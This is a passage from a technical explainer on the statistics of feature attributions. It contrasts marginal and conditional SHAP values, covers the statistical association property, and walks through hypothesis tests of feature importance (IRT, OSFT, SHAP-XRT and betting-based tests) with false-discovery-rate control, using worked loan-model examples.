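SHAP has two versions, which researchers now call marginal and conditional Shapley values, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for calculating them. The marginal version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, whereas the conditional version fills them in with values consistent with the known ones.

The loan model shows the difference. Suppose the bank also records postcodes, which the model ignores. The refused applicant earns 30 and lives in a postcode where the average income is also 30, against 40 for all applicants. We can assume that the other features are unrelated to income and postcode. The marginal values are +2 for income and 0 for the postcode, as before. For the conditional values, we have to consider both orders of revealing the two facts:

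- If we reveal the postcode first, the expected income falls from 40 to 30 and the expected risk rises by 2 points. Revealing the income then changes nothing.
- If we reveal the income first, the risk rises by 2 points, and revealing the postcode changes nothing.

The average over both orders is +1 for income and +1 for the postcode. The postcode's +1 is a false positive if it is taken to mean that the model uses postcodes, but it is correct if it is taken to mean that knowing the postcode helps predict the applicant's score. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that an ignored feature can get a non-zero conditional value in any linear model, unless it is independent of the other features.

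It might seem that conditional values would at least get the suppressor right, since they take the data into account. They don't. If we know only $x_1$, the expected output is $\tanh(x_1)$, which follows from Bayes' rule. If we know only $x_2$, it is zero. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{y + \tanh(x_1)}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{y - \tanh(x_1)}{2}$$

| Case | Marginal $\phi_1$ | Marginal $\phi_2$ | Conditional $\phi_1$ | Conditional $\phi_2$ |
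|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 1$, noise 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| $y = 1$, noise −2 | −1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The conditional score for $x_2$ is never zero. It is the average of the information $x_2$ provides on its own, which is none, and the information it provides once $x_1$ is known, which can be a lot. A user who wants only one of these can't recover it from the score alone.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real applications to argue that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. This is reasonable, but the suppressor example shows that a conditional score that is "true to the data" does not necessarily mean the feature is associated with the outcome.

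### How often people confuse the two

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME. Of the 150 that used one of the methods to explain a model, 42% drew conclusions about the data. One of these papers used SHAP scores to infer which smartphone features customers prefer.

Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions were correct. They simulated data in which each feature had a known, linear effect, trained models on the data, and compared the explanations with the true effects. The SHAP and LIME explanations often differed from the true effects, sometimes even in sign. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

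Part of the reason is that a SHAP score depends on how far the applicant is from the average. The refused applicant's income gets a score of +2 only because it is below average. Someone who reads the score as "income has a positive effect on risk" is wrong about the model, whether or not the model is right about the data. Dividing the score by the distance from the average gives 2 / (30 − 40) = −0.2, the model's weight on income. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helps but doesn't remove the problem, since the model may be wrong about the data. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, and other methods to test them.

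### Should correctness have a formal definition?

Haufe and colleagues blame such mistakes on how explanation methods are developed. Researchers typically start with an algorithm and then look for uses. The original LIME paper, for instance, never defines which features a correct explanation would highlight, so importance is whatever the algorithm computes, and nobody can show that its output is wrong.

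They want researchers to begin with what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, and only then design a method and check it, both by proof and on data where the right answer is known. One benefit of formalizing the problem is that researchers may discover it can't be solved with the available data. They cite a proof by Karimi and colleagues that recommending real-world changes to reverse a decision generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal structure behind the data, which observations alone can't provide.

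Their own candidate for a formal requirement is the statistical association property. A method has this property if a feature's score is significantly different from zero only when the feature is associated with the outcome:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

By this standard, a non-zero score for $x_2$ is a false positive. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, both versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient and permutation importance among the methods that fail. Deletion-style metrics can't detect this failure, because removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that highlights it looks faithful.

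They argue that most of what people want from explanations requires this property. A doctor who sees age highlighted for a disease unrelated to age may wrongly reject a good model. A scientist may waste an experiment on a suppressor. A patient who changes a feature to change the model's output may gain nothing, just as treating a symptom may not cure the disease.

Some methods do have the property under known conditions. One is Pattern, which Haufe and other colleagues proposed in 2014. It scores each feature in a linear model by the feature's covariance with the model's output. In the suppressor example, the output is $x_1 - x_2$, and its covariance with $x_2$ equals the covariance of $\eta$ with $y$, which is zero, so $x_2$ scores 0. The score for $x_1$ is 1.

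But an auditor wants to know what the model uses, and the model uses $x_2$. If the second instrument breaks, the predictions will get worse, yet Pattern gives $x_2$ a score of zero. A developer who trusted Pattern and dropped $x_2$ would see accuracy fall from 100% to 84%, even after refitting the model. As a claim about the model, the zero that Haufe and colleagues consider correct is a false negative.

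They anticipate part of this reply with the example of a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose an aptitude test gives men five points more than equally able women, and the model removes this bias by subtracting five points from the men's results. A non-zero SHAP score is enough for an auditor who enforces a ban on any use of sex, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats equally able people equally needs more information and could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the score alone.

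The case for a formal definition is strong, but the statistical association property can't be the only definition. It is a sensible requirement for a scientist looking for features related to a disease, but a bad one for a developer deciding which inputs to keep. Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of correctness. They note that a regulator, a doctor and a developer need different information, and that no current method serves all three.

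### When the null hypothesis is never true

Even a clear claim about the model can lead to a useless test. The natural null hypothesis for "the model uses this feature" is that the output is independent of the feature, given the other features. Burns and colleagues point out that this hypothesis is always false for a dense neural network, because every input is connected to the output through chains of weights whose effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly.

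If the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that has learned almost the same rule, the weight of the phone digit might be 0.0001 instead of zero. Changing the digit from 7 to 0 would then lower the risk score by 0.0007 points, which makes no practical difference. But the network does depend on the digit, so a test of exact independence would correctly report it, along with every other feature. Because the null hypothesis is never true, the test can't produce a false positive, and its perfect error rate is worthless.

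One repair is to set a **minimum effect size** $\delta$. The null hypothesis becomes that replacing the feature changes the output by no more than $\delta$ on average:

$$H_0: E\,\big|f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_j, x_{-j})\big| \le \delta$$

Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is the new value of the feature. Suppose the bank considers a change of up to half a point in the score negligible. If the new digits are random, replacing a 7 changes the score by about 0.0003 points on average, so the null hypothesis is true and reporting the digit would be a false positive. Replacing the applicant's income with that of a random applicant changes the score by at least 2 points on average, so income counts as important.

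The choice of $\delta$ is a judgement about what matters, and the bank has to make it before seeing the results. An average can hide a large effect on a few people, so an auditor looking for discrimination might prefer to limit the largest change.

Burns and colleagues use a different fix, a **comparison distribution**. As in the earlier test of the applicant's debt, they compare the original output with the outputs for values drawn from a replacement distribution. The null hypothesis can be true even if the network uses the feature, as long as the feature's value is typical. In one of their tests, the network estimates the sum of the absolute values of 25 features, so all of them contribute to every prediction, but they count a feature as important only if its value came from a distribution centred on 4 instead of the usual 0.

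The two repairs can disagree. Income is important by the minimum effect size, but it was not significant in the earlier test with replacement values. A feature can also be significant but fall short of the minimum effect size. Suppose the network takes in the last four digits of the applicant's phone number, and a higher number raises the score, but by at most a thousandth of a point. If an applicant's number ends in 9998, probably none of 99 random replacements will give a higher score, and the p-value will be 0.01. The test depends only on the order of the outputs, so a tiny effect can be significant if the value is extreme.

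A simple way to combine the repairs is to count every replacement whose output is higher than the original output minus $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, all 99 replacements of the phone number would count, and the p-value would be 1.

The replacement distribution is part of the claim too. Burns and colleagues say the new values should produce plausible inputs. A different distribution can change the conclusion, much as a different baseline changed the sign of the income score.

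### Explanations as summaries of a function

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, offer a more general account of why the question has to come first. A statistic such as the mean reduces a large data set to a single number. An explanation does the same to a model, which is a function with perhaps thousands of inputs. They define a statistic of a function as any rule that takes a function $f$, a distribution of data $\mathcal{D}$ and a case $x$, and returns a short list of numbers:

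$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

SHAP, LIME and the gradient all fit this definition, as do error rates and measures of fairness. On this view, a SHAP value is no more true or false than a mean. A town's mean income is a correct figure, but if a few residents are billionaires, it is a poor answer to the question of what a typical resident earns.

Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and its relation to that idea is clear. For example, a counterfactual explanation shows what would need to change to get a different prediction, by giving the smallest change that would do so. They don't think feature attributions have an interpretation in this sense. All of them are supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they can't all be capturing the same idea. Bordt and colleagues contrast this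 with computability, for which several mathematicians proposed definitions that turned out to be equivalent.

The Shapley axioms specify how to divide the credit once we know $v(S)$, the value of each set of known features, but not how to fill in the unknown ones. Marginal and conditional Shapley values both satisfy the axioms, yet they gave the postcode different amounts of credit. Defenders of SHAP could respond that it follows from a short list of reasonable axioms, and Bordt and colleagues accept that such a derivation can show that a formula captures an idea, but the axioms don't determine which of the two versions to use.

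Bordt and colleagues also warn that people can misread a statistic even when it has a clear interpretation. For example, people often take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A statistic without a clear interpretation is even easier to misread. One common mistake is to conclude that a model is fair because an explanation gives a protected attribute a score of zero. Bordt and colleagues recommend using a measure of fairness to judge whether a model is fair, instead of inferring it from an explanation.

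Haufe and colleagues want to test explanation methods on data with known answers. Bordt and colleagues think such tests are useful for studying how a method behaves but can't show what its output means. They say it would be absurd to benchmark the mean against the median on a set of sample distributions. The two positions are compatible if the question is chosen before the methods are compared. Neither the mean nor the median is better in general, but there is a correct answer to which of them better estimates the centre of a given distribution from 20 observations.

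### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores, which would make their claims more specific. Authors should state which output they are explaining, what counts as a feature, and what baseline they use. They should also explain how they fill in missing features, how they sample, and which axioms the method satisfies. The remaining items cover random variation, checks on whether the scores depend on the trained model, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

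The paper includes an example for a credit-risk model with 14 features. It specifies that the output is the probability of default, that the scores are marginal Shapley values, and that values for the missing features come from 1,000 training records. It also discloses that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. From this, a reader would know that a non-zero score is a claim about the model, and that some of the inputs behind it may be unrealistic.

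The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. It also doesn't require a null hypothesis, a cut-off or a false positive rate, so researchers could complete all ten items without defining what would count as an error. The table below adds a null hypothesis for each kind of claim and lists the details a reader would need to check the claim.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Suitable use | Details to report |
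|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses feature $j$ | Replacing $x_j$ alone changes the output by no more than $\delta$ on average | Checking for a banned attribute, removing unused inputs | Output explained, replacement distribution, $\delta$ |
| This value of feature $j$ raised this prediction unusually far | The output is no higher than it tends to be with replacement values | Explaining or challenging a single decision | Output explained, replacement distribution, number of draws |
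| Feature $j$ is associated with the outcome | $X_j \perp Y$ | Searching for possible markers of a disease | Source of the data, measure of association |
| Feature $j$ helps to predict the outcome once the other features are known | $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$ | Deciding which measurements are worth collecting | List of the other features, how the test handles their correlations |
| Changing feature $j$ in the real world would change the outcome | Intervening on $X_j$ leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged | Choosing a treatment or policy | Experimental design or causal assumptions |

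## Testing which features mattered to a prediction

The claim "this value of feature $j$ raised this prediction unusually far" is the easiest one in the table above to test, because anyone who can run the model can generate as much evidence as they like. Burns and colleagues designed two tests for it, one that replaces each feature many times and one that replaces each feature only once. Both aim to limit the false discovery rate among the features they report.

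### The Interpretability Randomization Test

The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) extends the earlier test of the applicant's debt to a whole list of features. The user chooses which features to test (or groups of features, such as patches of an image), a replacement distribution, a number of draws $K$ and a target FDR $\alpha$. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original case and record a test statistic $t$, which is usually the output itself.
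2. Draw a new value for the first feature, leave the others alone, run the model again and record the new statistic. Do this $K$ times, giving $\tilde t^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde t^{(K)}$.
3. Count the draws that are at least as extreme as the original and calculate

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{k : \tilde t^{(k)} \ge t\}}{K+1}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other feature.
5. Correct the p-values for the number of tests, and report the features that remain significant.

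Suppose the bank's model also uses the number of credit cards an applicant holds, and we test that feature with $K = 99$ replacement values. If four of them give a risk score at least as high as the applicant's, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05.

The p-value is valid because, under the null hypothesis, the applicant's own value is one more draw from the replacement distribution. The original score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores (itself and the 99 new ones), so it has a 5% chance of being one of the top five. Ties can only make the p-value larger. This reasoning requires no assumptions about the model, so it works for a neural network as well as for the loan formula.

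The 5% error rate is an average over applicants whose number of credit cards is an ordinary draw. The false positives are those whose number happens to fall in the top 5%. Repeating the test on the refused applicant's file would give roughly the same p-value each time, because the number of cards in it is fixed. The bank therefore can't tell an individual applicant that this explanation has a 95% chance of being right.

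### Correcting for many features

Suppose the IRT gives these p-values for ten features, sorted from smallest to largest:

| Rank $i$ | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit, $0.05\,i/10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.050 |

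With no correction, five features are significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here and leaves only two features significant. It limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than limiting the false discovery rate (FDR).

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Burns and colleagues use, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

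$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,\alpha}{N}$$

and reports every feature up to that rank. Here $N$ is the number of features and $p_{(i)}$ the $i$-th smallest p-value. In the example it reports four. The reasoning is that if we report every feature with a p-value of at most 0.018, we expect no more than 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false positives. Spread over four reported features, that is 4.5%, which is acceptable. Adding the fifth feature would raise the estimate to 10 × 0.03 / 5 = 6%.

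Benjamini–Hochberg is proven to control the FDR when the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain positive ways. The IRT doesn't ensure either, since it compares every feature's replacements with the same original output. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, controls the FDR under any dependence. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 2.9 for ten features, so it would report only the first feature in the table. Burns and colleagues mention this option but prefer Benjamini–Hochberg because it controlled the FDR well enough in their simulations.

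The number of draws also limits how small a p-value can be. With $K = 100$, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If there are 100 features and the target FDR is 0.2, the limit at rank $i$ is $0.002\,i$, so even the smallest p-value doesn't pass until rank five, and the test reports either no features or at least five. Five features at the minimum p-value are enough, as are ten with p-values of 2/101 or less. If a prediction depends on only three features, the list will usually be empty, however strong their effects are.

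More draws solve this. To report even one of 100 features at a target of 0.2, the user needs $K \ge 499$, or about 50,000 runs of the model for one prediction. A target of 0.05 requires $K \ge 1{,}999$.

### The One-Shot Feature Test

So many runs are impractical when a large neural network has to generate each replacement. The second test, the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), replaces each feature only once and records the difference

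$$z_i = t(f(x)) - t(f(\tilde x^{(i)}))$$

where $\tilde x^{(i)}$ is the case with feature $i$ replaced. If the null hypothesis is true for a feature, its original and new values are draws from the same distribution, so the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. Large negative differences therefore give an idea of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The test uses the smallest cut-off $z^*$ that satisfies

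$$\frac{1+\#\{i : z_i \le -z^*\}}{\#\{i : z_i \ge z^*\}} \le \alpha$$

and reports all features with $z_i \ge z^*$. Burns and colleagues borrowed this rule from knockoffs, a method for testing claims about the data.

Suppose the ten differences are 9.1, 7.4, 6.0, 5.2, 3.8, 2.5, 1.2, 0.4, −0.9 and −2.1, and the target is 0.2:

| Cut-off | Differences at or above it | Differences at or below its negative | Ratio |
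|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3.8 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

The smallest cut-off that works is 2.5, so the test reports six features. The 1 in the numerator prevents the test from reporting fewer than five features at a target of 0.2, or fewer than 20 at a target of 0.05. Users can work around this minimum by pooling the features from many cases into one test.

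This version tests for features that raise the output. To find features that either raise or lower it, the user draws one more replacement and measures each output's squared distance from that replacement's output.

The OSFT's guarantee depends on the differences being independent. In the loan model, they are independent if the features are, because each difference is $w_j(x_j - \tilde x_j)$ and involves only one feature. The proof no longer applies if features are correlated or if the effect of one depends on another, as it usually does in a neural network. The result also depends heavily on a single random draw, so running the test again can produce a different list.

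### Results on synthetic data

Burns and colleagues first tried both tests on simulated data for which they could work out whether each null hypothesis was true. Each feature had a 30% chance of coming from an unusual distribution centred on 4. Otherwise it came from an ordinary distribution, which they also used for the replacements. In one version of the data, the ordinary distribution was centred on 0. In the other, it was centred on a weighted sum of the preceding features, which made the features correlated.

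They explained two models. One was the neural network described earlier, which estimates the sum of the absolute values of 25 features. The other had 50 pairs of features, and added a certain amount to the output whenever both members of a pair had an absolute value of at least 3. Burns and colleagues call it discontinuous because the output jumps at that threshold. With a target FDR of 0.2 and $K = 100$ for the IRT, the one-sided tests gave these results:

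| Features | Model | IRT: FDR | IRT: power | OSFT: FDR | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.212 | 0.962 |
| Independent | Discontinuous | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.142 | 0.611 |
| Correlated | Discontinuous | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.025 |

The first row is encouraging for the IRT. With independent tests, Benjamini–Hochberg should keep the FDR at the target times the share of null hypotheses that are true, which is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the IRT's observed FDR was 0.139. The OSFT's was 0.212, slightly over the 0.2 target. The table has no standard errors, so this excess could be chance.

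In the second row, the IRT found less than half as many of the important features as the OSFT, probably because the number of draws was limited. The way the data were generated implies that about eight in 100 features are important on average, and that about five reach the smallest possible p-value. Five is about the minimum the correction requires, so the IRT would report a good list in some runs and nothing in others.

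The last row shows that a low FDR isn't enough, because the IRT made no false discoveries but also had no power. The ordinary values of correlated features can lie well beyond 3. Replacing one of these features then doesn't switch its pair off, so the output stays the same. An empty list from this test satisfies the guarantee but fails the second of Watson's conditions for a severe test, so it isn't evidence that the model ignores the features.

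Burns and colleagues also compared their tests with LIME, SHAP, three gradient-based methods and L2X, which trains a second network to pick out informative features. None of these methods has a built-in cut-off, so the researchers gave each one the best cut-off for every level of FDR, as if the user knew the right answers. The IRT and OSFT still had higher power at the FDR levels of interest, except for the neural network with independent features, where they roughly matched the best of the other methods.

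This is a good result, but the comparison favoured the new tests in two ways. First, the tests drew replacements from exactly the right distribution, which is rarely possible with real data. Second, the benchmark used the tests' own definition of importance, which counts an ordinary value as unimportant even when the network uses it. SHAP and the gradient were not designed to make that distinction.

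### Images and film reviews

Burns and colleagues used only the OSFT on real data. They applied it to Inception v3, an image classifier then several years old, using 50 photographs from ImageNet. They drew boxes by hand around objects, parts of objects and pieces of background, and filled each box using an inpainting model, which generates plausible content that matches the surroundings. At a target FDR of 0.2, the test flagged 72 of 222 boxes as important. When an object detector and a random procedure chose the boxes instead, it flagged 50 of 169.

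In one photograph of two impala, LIME highlighted the one on the left and the OSFT highlighted the one on the right. Painting over the right-hand impala greatly reduced the classifier's confidence in the label "impala", while painting over the left-hand one barely changed it. Either highlight would have looked reasonable to a person, but only the OSFT's matched the model's behaviour.

They also tested every word in 1,000 film reviews that BERT, a language model from 2018, had classified as positive or negative. A second copy of BERT suggested replacements for each word. At a target of 0.15, the test reported about 4% of 95,518 words. Many were expected, such as "terrible", "disappointed" and "wonderful", but the list for one misclassified review also included "You" and "though".

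Neither experiment had known correct answers, so neither could measure the FDR or the power. If the FDR in the reviews was 15%, around 570 of the roughly 3,800 reported words were false positives. The guarantee covers the pooled list, so these could be spread over all the reviews or concentrated in a few. All of the roughly four words in a single review's explanation could be false positives.

It is also doubtful whether the guarantee applied at all. The differences for patches of the same image share an original output, and the classifier combines information from all of them, so they are unlikely to be independent. Burns and colleagues prove a looser bound for this situation. If the images are independent of each other and each has at most $N$ patches, then

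$$\text{FDR} \le N\alpha$$

The 50 images had 222 patches in total, so at least one image had five or more. The bound is therefore at least 5 × 0.2 = 1, which every list satisfies. For the film reviews, the bound is at least 96 × 0.15, or about 14. Any meaningful control in these experiments depends on the assumption of independence.

A more cautious user could bring the bound back to 0.2 by testing one patch per image. With up to five patches per image, a cut-off rule with $\alpha = 0.04$ would also give a bound of 0.2, but the test would then have to report either no patches or at least 25.

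The results also depended on the boxes' exact positions. Burns and colleagues moved each automatically chosen box by one pixel in each direction and ran the test again. On average, 75% of the patches reported in either of two runs were reported in both. If each run produced 50 patches, about 43 would be the same. Some of the difference may come from the new random replacements rather than the shift.

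### Choosing the replacement distribution

In another photograph, the classifier gave the label "airship" a probability of 0.97. Replacing the airship lowered this to 0.05, and the test correctly reported that the airship mattered. But it also reported that an empty patch of sky mattered, because the inpainting model had filled the patch with something unrealistic, which lowered the probability to 0.81. Burns and colleagues found that unrealistic replacements caused many of their more surprising results. They point out that users can at least look at the replacement and see what went wrong, which is harder with a method that only returns scores.

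The guarantee assumes that an ordinary feature and its replacement come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that the effects of a feature's ordinary values on the output follow a bell curve, and the effects of the replacements follow the same curve shifted one standard deviation lower. A test at the 0.05 level would then report about 26% of ordinary values instead of 5%. If the replacements' effects had the right average but only half the spread, it would report about 21%. Drawing more replacements doesn't help, because it only estimates the wrong distribution more precisely.

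The choice between two realistic replacement distributions can change what the test measures. When the bank tested the applicant's debt, it drew replacement figures from applicants in general, and two of the 99 gave a score at least as high as the original. If it had drawn them only from applicants with similar incomes, who tend to spend more of their income on debt, perhaps 14 of the 99 would have done so, for a p-value of 0.15. In that case, the applicant's debt would be unusual among all applicants but not among those with similar incomes. The bank has to decide which comparison it wants before running the test.

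To test a feature, Burns and colleagues hold the others fixed and replace it with values that fit them, since models can behave oddly on inputs unlike their training data. They suggest using a second model to filter out unrealistic replacements. Inpainting models, which fill in missing parts of an image, have improved a great deal since 2020 but can still produce unrealistic replacements. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four of these models for explaining a seal detector. Two of them, LaMa and FLUX.1-dev, often produced unrealistic or incomplete results. The researchers chose a third, Stable Diffusion, by looking at the images, so their method still relied on visual judgement at an earlier stage.

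*Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) uses a more objective check. It starts with an image from the generating model, hides part of it, fills in the gap, and repeats this 60 times with different gaps. If the replacements come from the right distribution, the image's content may change but its quality should not get worse. Errors too small to see after one round can build up over 60, so this is a fairly severe test of the replacements.

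Text raises similar problems because most current language models generate words from left to right, but a good replacement for a word also has to fit what comes after it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) argues that there is no general, computationally efficient way to draw replacements from exactly the right distribution by adjusting such a model's word probabilities during generation. Existing methods either approximate that distribution or train a different model.

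Explaining a chatbot is also difficult because the same prompt can produce different answers. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore compares sets of answers. It measures how similar the answers to the original prompt are to each other, and how similar they are to the answers produced when one token (a word or part of a word) is swapped for a close neighbour. The token matters if the second similarity is lower. The method reports the size of the difference and a p-value.

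Comparing a word only with its neighbours tests a narrow claim. Replacing "terrible" with "awful" may leave the answers unchanged even if the model relies heavily on the word, so a non-significant result means only that the choice between those two words doesn't affect the answers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead lets the token take any value in the model's vocabulary. It measures how much more probable the response becomes when the token has its actual value, but doesn't test whether the difference is statistically significant.

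### Shapley values as tests

Replacing one feature at a time can miss features that provide the same evidence. If a photograph shows two impala and either is enough for the classifier, painting over one of them doesn't change the prediction, so neither will be significant. Shapley values avoid this by also measuring what a feature adds when other features are unknown.

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, turned each of these comparisons into a test. For a feature $j$ and a set $C$ of other features, the null hypothesis is that revealing $j$ makes no difference to the distribution of outputs when only $C$ is known:

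$$H_0:\; f(\tilde X_{C\cup\{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} f(\tilde X_C)$$

Here $\tilde X_C$ is the case with everything outside $C$ replaced by random values that fit $C$, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The p-value has the same form as in the IRT, and the test is valid for any choice of statistic. If $C$ contains all the other features, the test is the IRT.

One experiment used a classifier that looks for malaria parasites in images of blood, with each image divided into quarters. Each quarter has eight possible sets $C$, and so eight tests. In an image with one infected cell, the infected quarter had a Shapley value close to 1, and all eight tests rejected the null hypothesis. In another image, two quarters contained infected cells, and each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For one of these quarters, the null hypothesis was rejected in exactly the four tests where the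 other infected quarter was unknown. The IRT would have missed this quarter, because it always leaves the other infected quarter in view.

The main result of the paper is a link between the size of a Shapley value and the p-values. Let $a$ be the output with feature $j$ revealed and $b$ the output without it, where both are probabilities between 0 and 1. The test counts how often $b \ge a$. Whatever the two values are, this count is never more than $1 + b - a$, since that expression is at least 1 when $b \ge a$ and never negative. If $\gamma$ is the average of $a - b$, then on average

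$$p \le 1-\frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma$$

So if revealing the feature raises the output by more than about 0.95 on average, the expected p-value is below 0.05. A smaller increase can also give a small p-value. If revealing a feature always raises the output from 0.5 to 0.6, the bound on the expected p-value is about 0.9, but the p-value will be as small as possible, because $b$ never reaches $a$.

A Shapley value is a weighted average of such differences. Teneggi and colleagues combine the tests for a feature by doubling the weighted average of their p-values, which gives a valid test of whether the feature matters for any set $C$. The expected p-value of the combined test is at most about $2(1-\phi_j)$, so it must be below 0.05 if the Shapley value $\phi_j$ is above about 0.975. The Shapley values for one prediction can't add up to more than 1, so two features rarely both have values that large.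 A feature with a smaller Shapley value may still have a small p-value, but we can't tell from the Shapley value alone.

Teneggi and colleagues begin their paper with a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, and ask which of these a doctor should report. By their own theorem, the values alone don't justify reporting any of them. The Shapley value of 0.5 in the second blood image was also too small for the theorem to justify rejecting a null hypothesis that was clearly false. They accept that Shapley values are a poor basis for testing, and say they wanted to understand them better, not to propose a new explanation method.

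A user who needs a guarantee should run the tests rather than rely on the scores. With ten features, there are 512 sets of other features to test each feature with, so it makes sense to choose a few relevant sets in advance. The user also has to decide how many random cases to average for each statistic. If the number is very large, any positive average effect, however tiny, gives the smallest possible p-value, so a minimum effect size is necessary here, as it was for the phone digit. In the blood images, the researchers filled hidden quarters with an average over the training images, although the theory calls for values that fit the rest of the image.

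### Betting against the null hypothesis

With an ordinary p-value, the user has to fix the number of draws in advance. Someone who keeps drawing until the p-value falls below 0.05 will reach that threshold by chance too often. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses a test that allows the user to stop at any time.

The test is a betting game. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis in each round. If $v_t$ is the fraction of the money at stake and $\kappa_t$ the payoff, between −1 and 1, the bettor's wealth is

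$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(1+v_t\,\kappa_t), \qquad W_0 = 1$$

Each payoff comes from comparing a real observation with one in which the feature has been swapped or replaced. If the null hypothesis is true, the two are interchangeable and the payoff is zero on average, for the same reason that the differences in the OSFT were as likely to be negative as positive. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the bettor's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$, and the chance of that in a fair game is at most $\alpha$. At the 0.05 level, the bettor has to turn 1 unit into 20. Someone who always stakes half their money on payoffs of 1 or −1 would get there after eight wins in a row.

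Teneggi and Sulam apply this to concepts instead of individual pixels. A radiologist, for example, may care whether a model considered the size of a lung nodule. Teneggi and Sulam measure how much of a concept an image contains by comparing the model's internal representation of the image with a vector for the concept, which can come from a model trained on both images and text. A significant result for "stripes" is therefore about the vector for "stripes", which may not match what people mean by the word.

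The method tests three null hypotheses. The first is that the output is independent of a concept across all images. The second is that the output is independent of the concept once the other concepts are known. For example, "stick" may be associated with the label "dog" but add no information once "tail" and "paws" are known. The third is that, for a single image, fixing the amount of one concept in addition to some others does not change the distribution of outputs.

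The second and third tests again require replacements that fit the known concepts. This is easier than inpainting because the researchers use only about 20 concepts, while an image may have 100,000 pixels, but the replacements are still approximate. In a simulation where the researchers knew the exact distribution, the test of the first hypothesis rejected true null hypotheses no more than 5% of the time, and it needed fewer rounds when the real effects were stronger. They rank the concepts by importance using the number of rounds, although they say that guarantees for this number are still an open question.

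An advantage of betting is that it makes it easy to correct for many tests. The final wealth is an example of an e-value, a measure of evidence that is large when the null hypothesis looks false. *Conformal ordering* (2026) describes the e-BH procedure, which sorts $N$ e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{N}{\alpha k}$$

e-BH then reports the $k$ concepts with the most wealth. This controls the FDR no matter how the tests depend on each other, which Benjamini–Hochberg does not do. Suppose ten concepts end with wealth of 150, 110, 80, 30 and, for the other six, less than 10. At a target of 0.05 the limits are 200, 100, 67, 50 and so on, so e-BH reports the first three concepts because the third is the last to reach its limit. Teneggi and Sulam use a stricter version in which the first concept has to reach 200 before the others count. It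 would report none of these concepts unless one had reached 200 earlier.

Researchers have since applied the same tools to other questions about models. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) adds e-BH to existing methods that search for a language model's behaviours, so users can limit the share of reported behaviours that aren't real.

### Regions chosen from the same image

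All these tests assume that the user chose the features without looking at their values. Suppose the bank tests the debt figure only for applicants in the top 10% for debt. If high debt raises the score, about half of these applicants, those in the top 5%, will have a p-value below 0.05 even if all the figures are ordinary draws. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, criticize Burns and colleagues for violating this assumption, because their human experts and object detector chose boxes by looking at the image. The criticism seems fair, since a box drawn around a conspicuous object is more likely than a random box to differ from whatever an inpainting model would put there.

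Saliency maps have a more severe version of the same problem because they pick out the region that looks most important, which exaggerates how unusual it is. Miwa and colleagues correct for this with selective inference, which calculates the p-value only among data that would have led to the same region being chosen.

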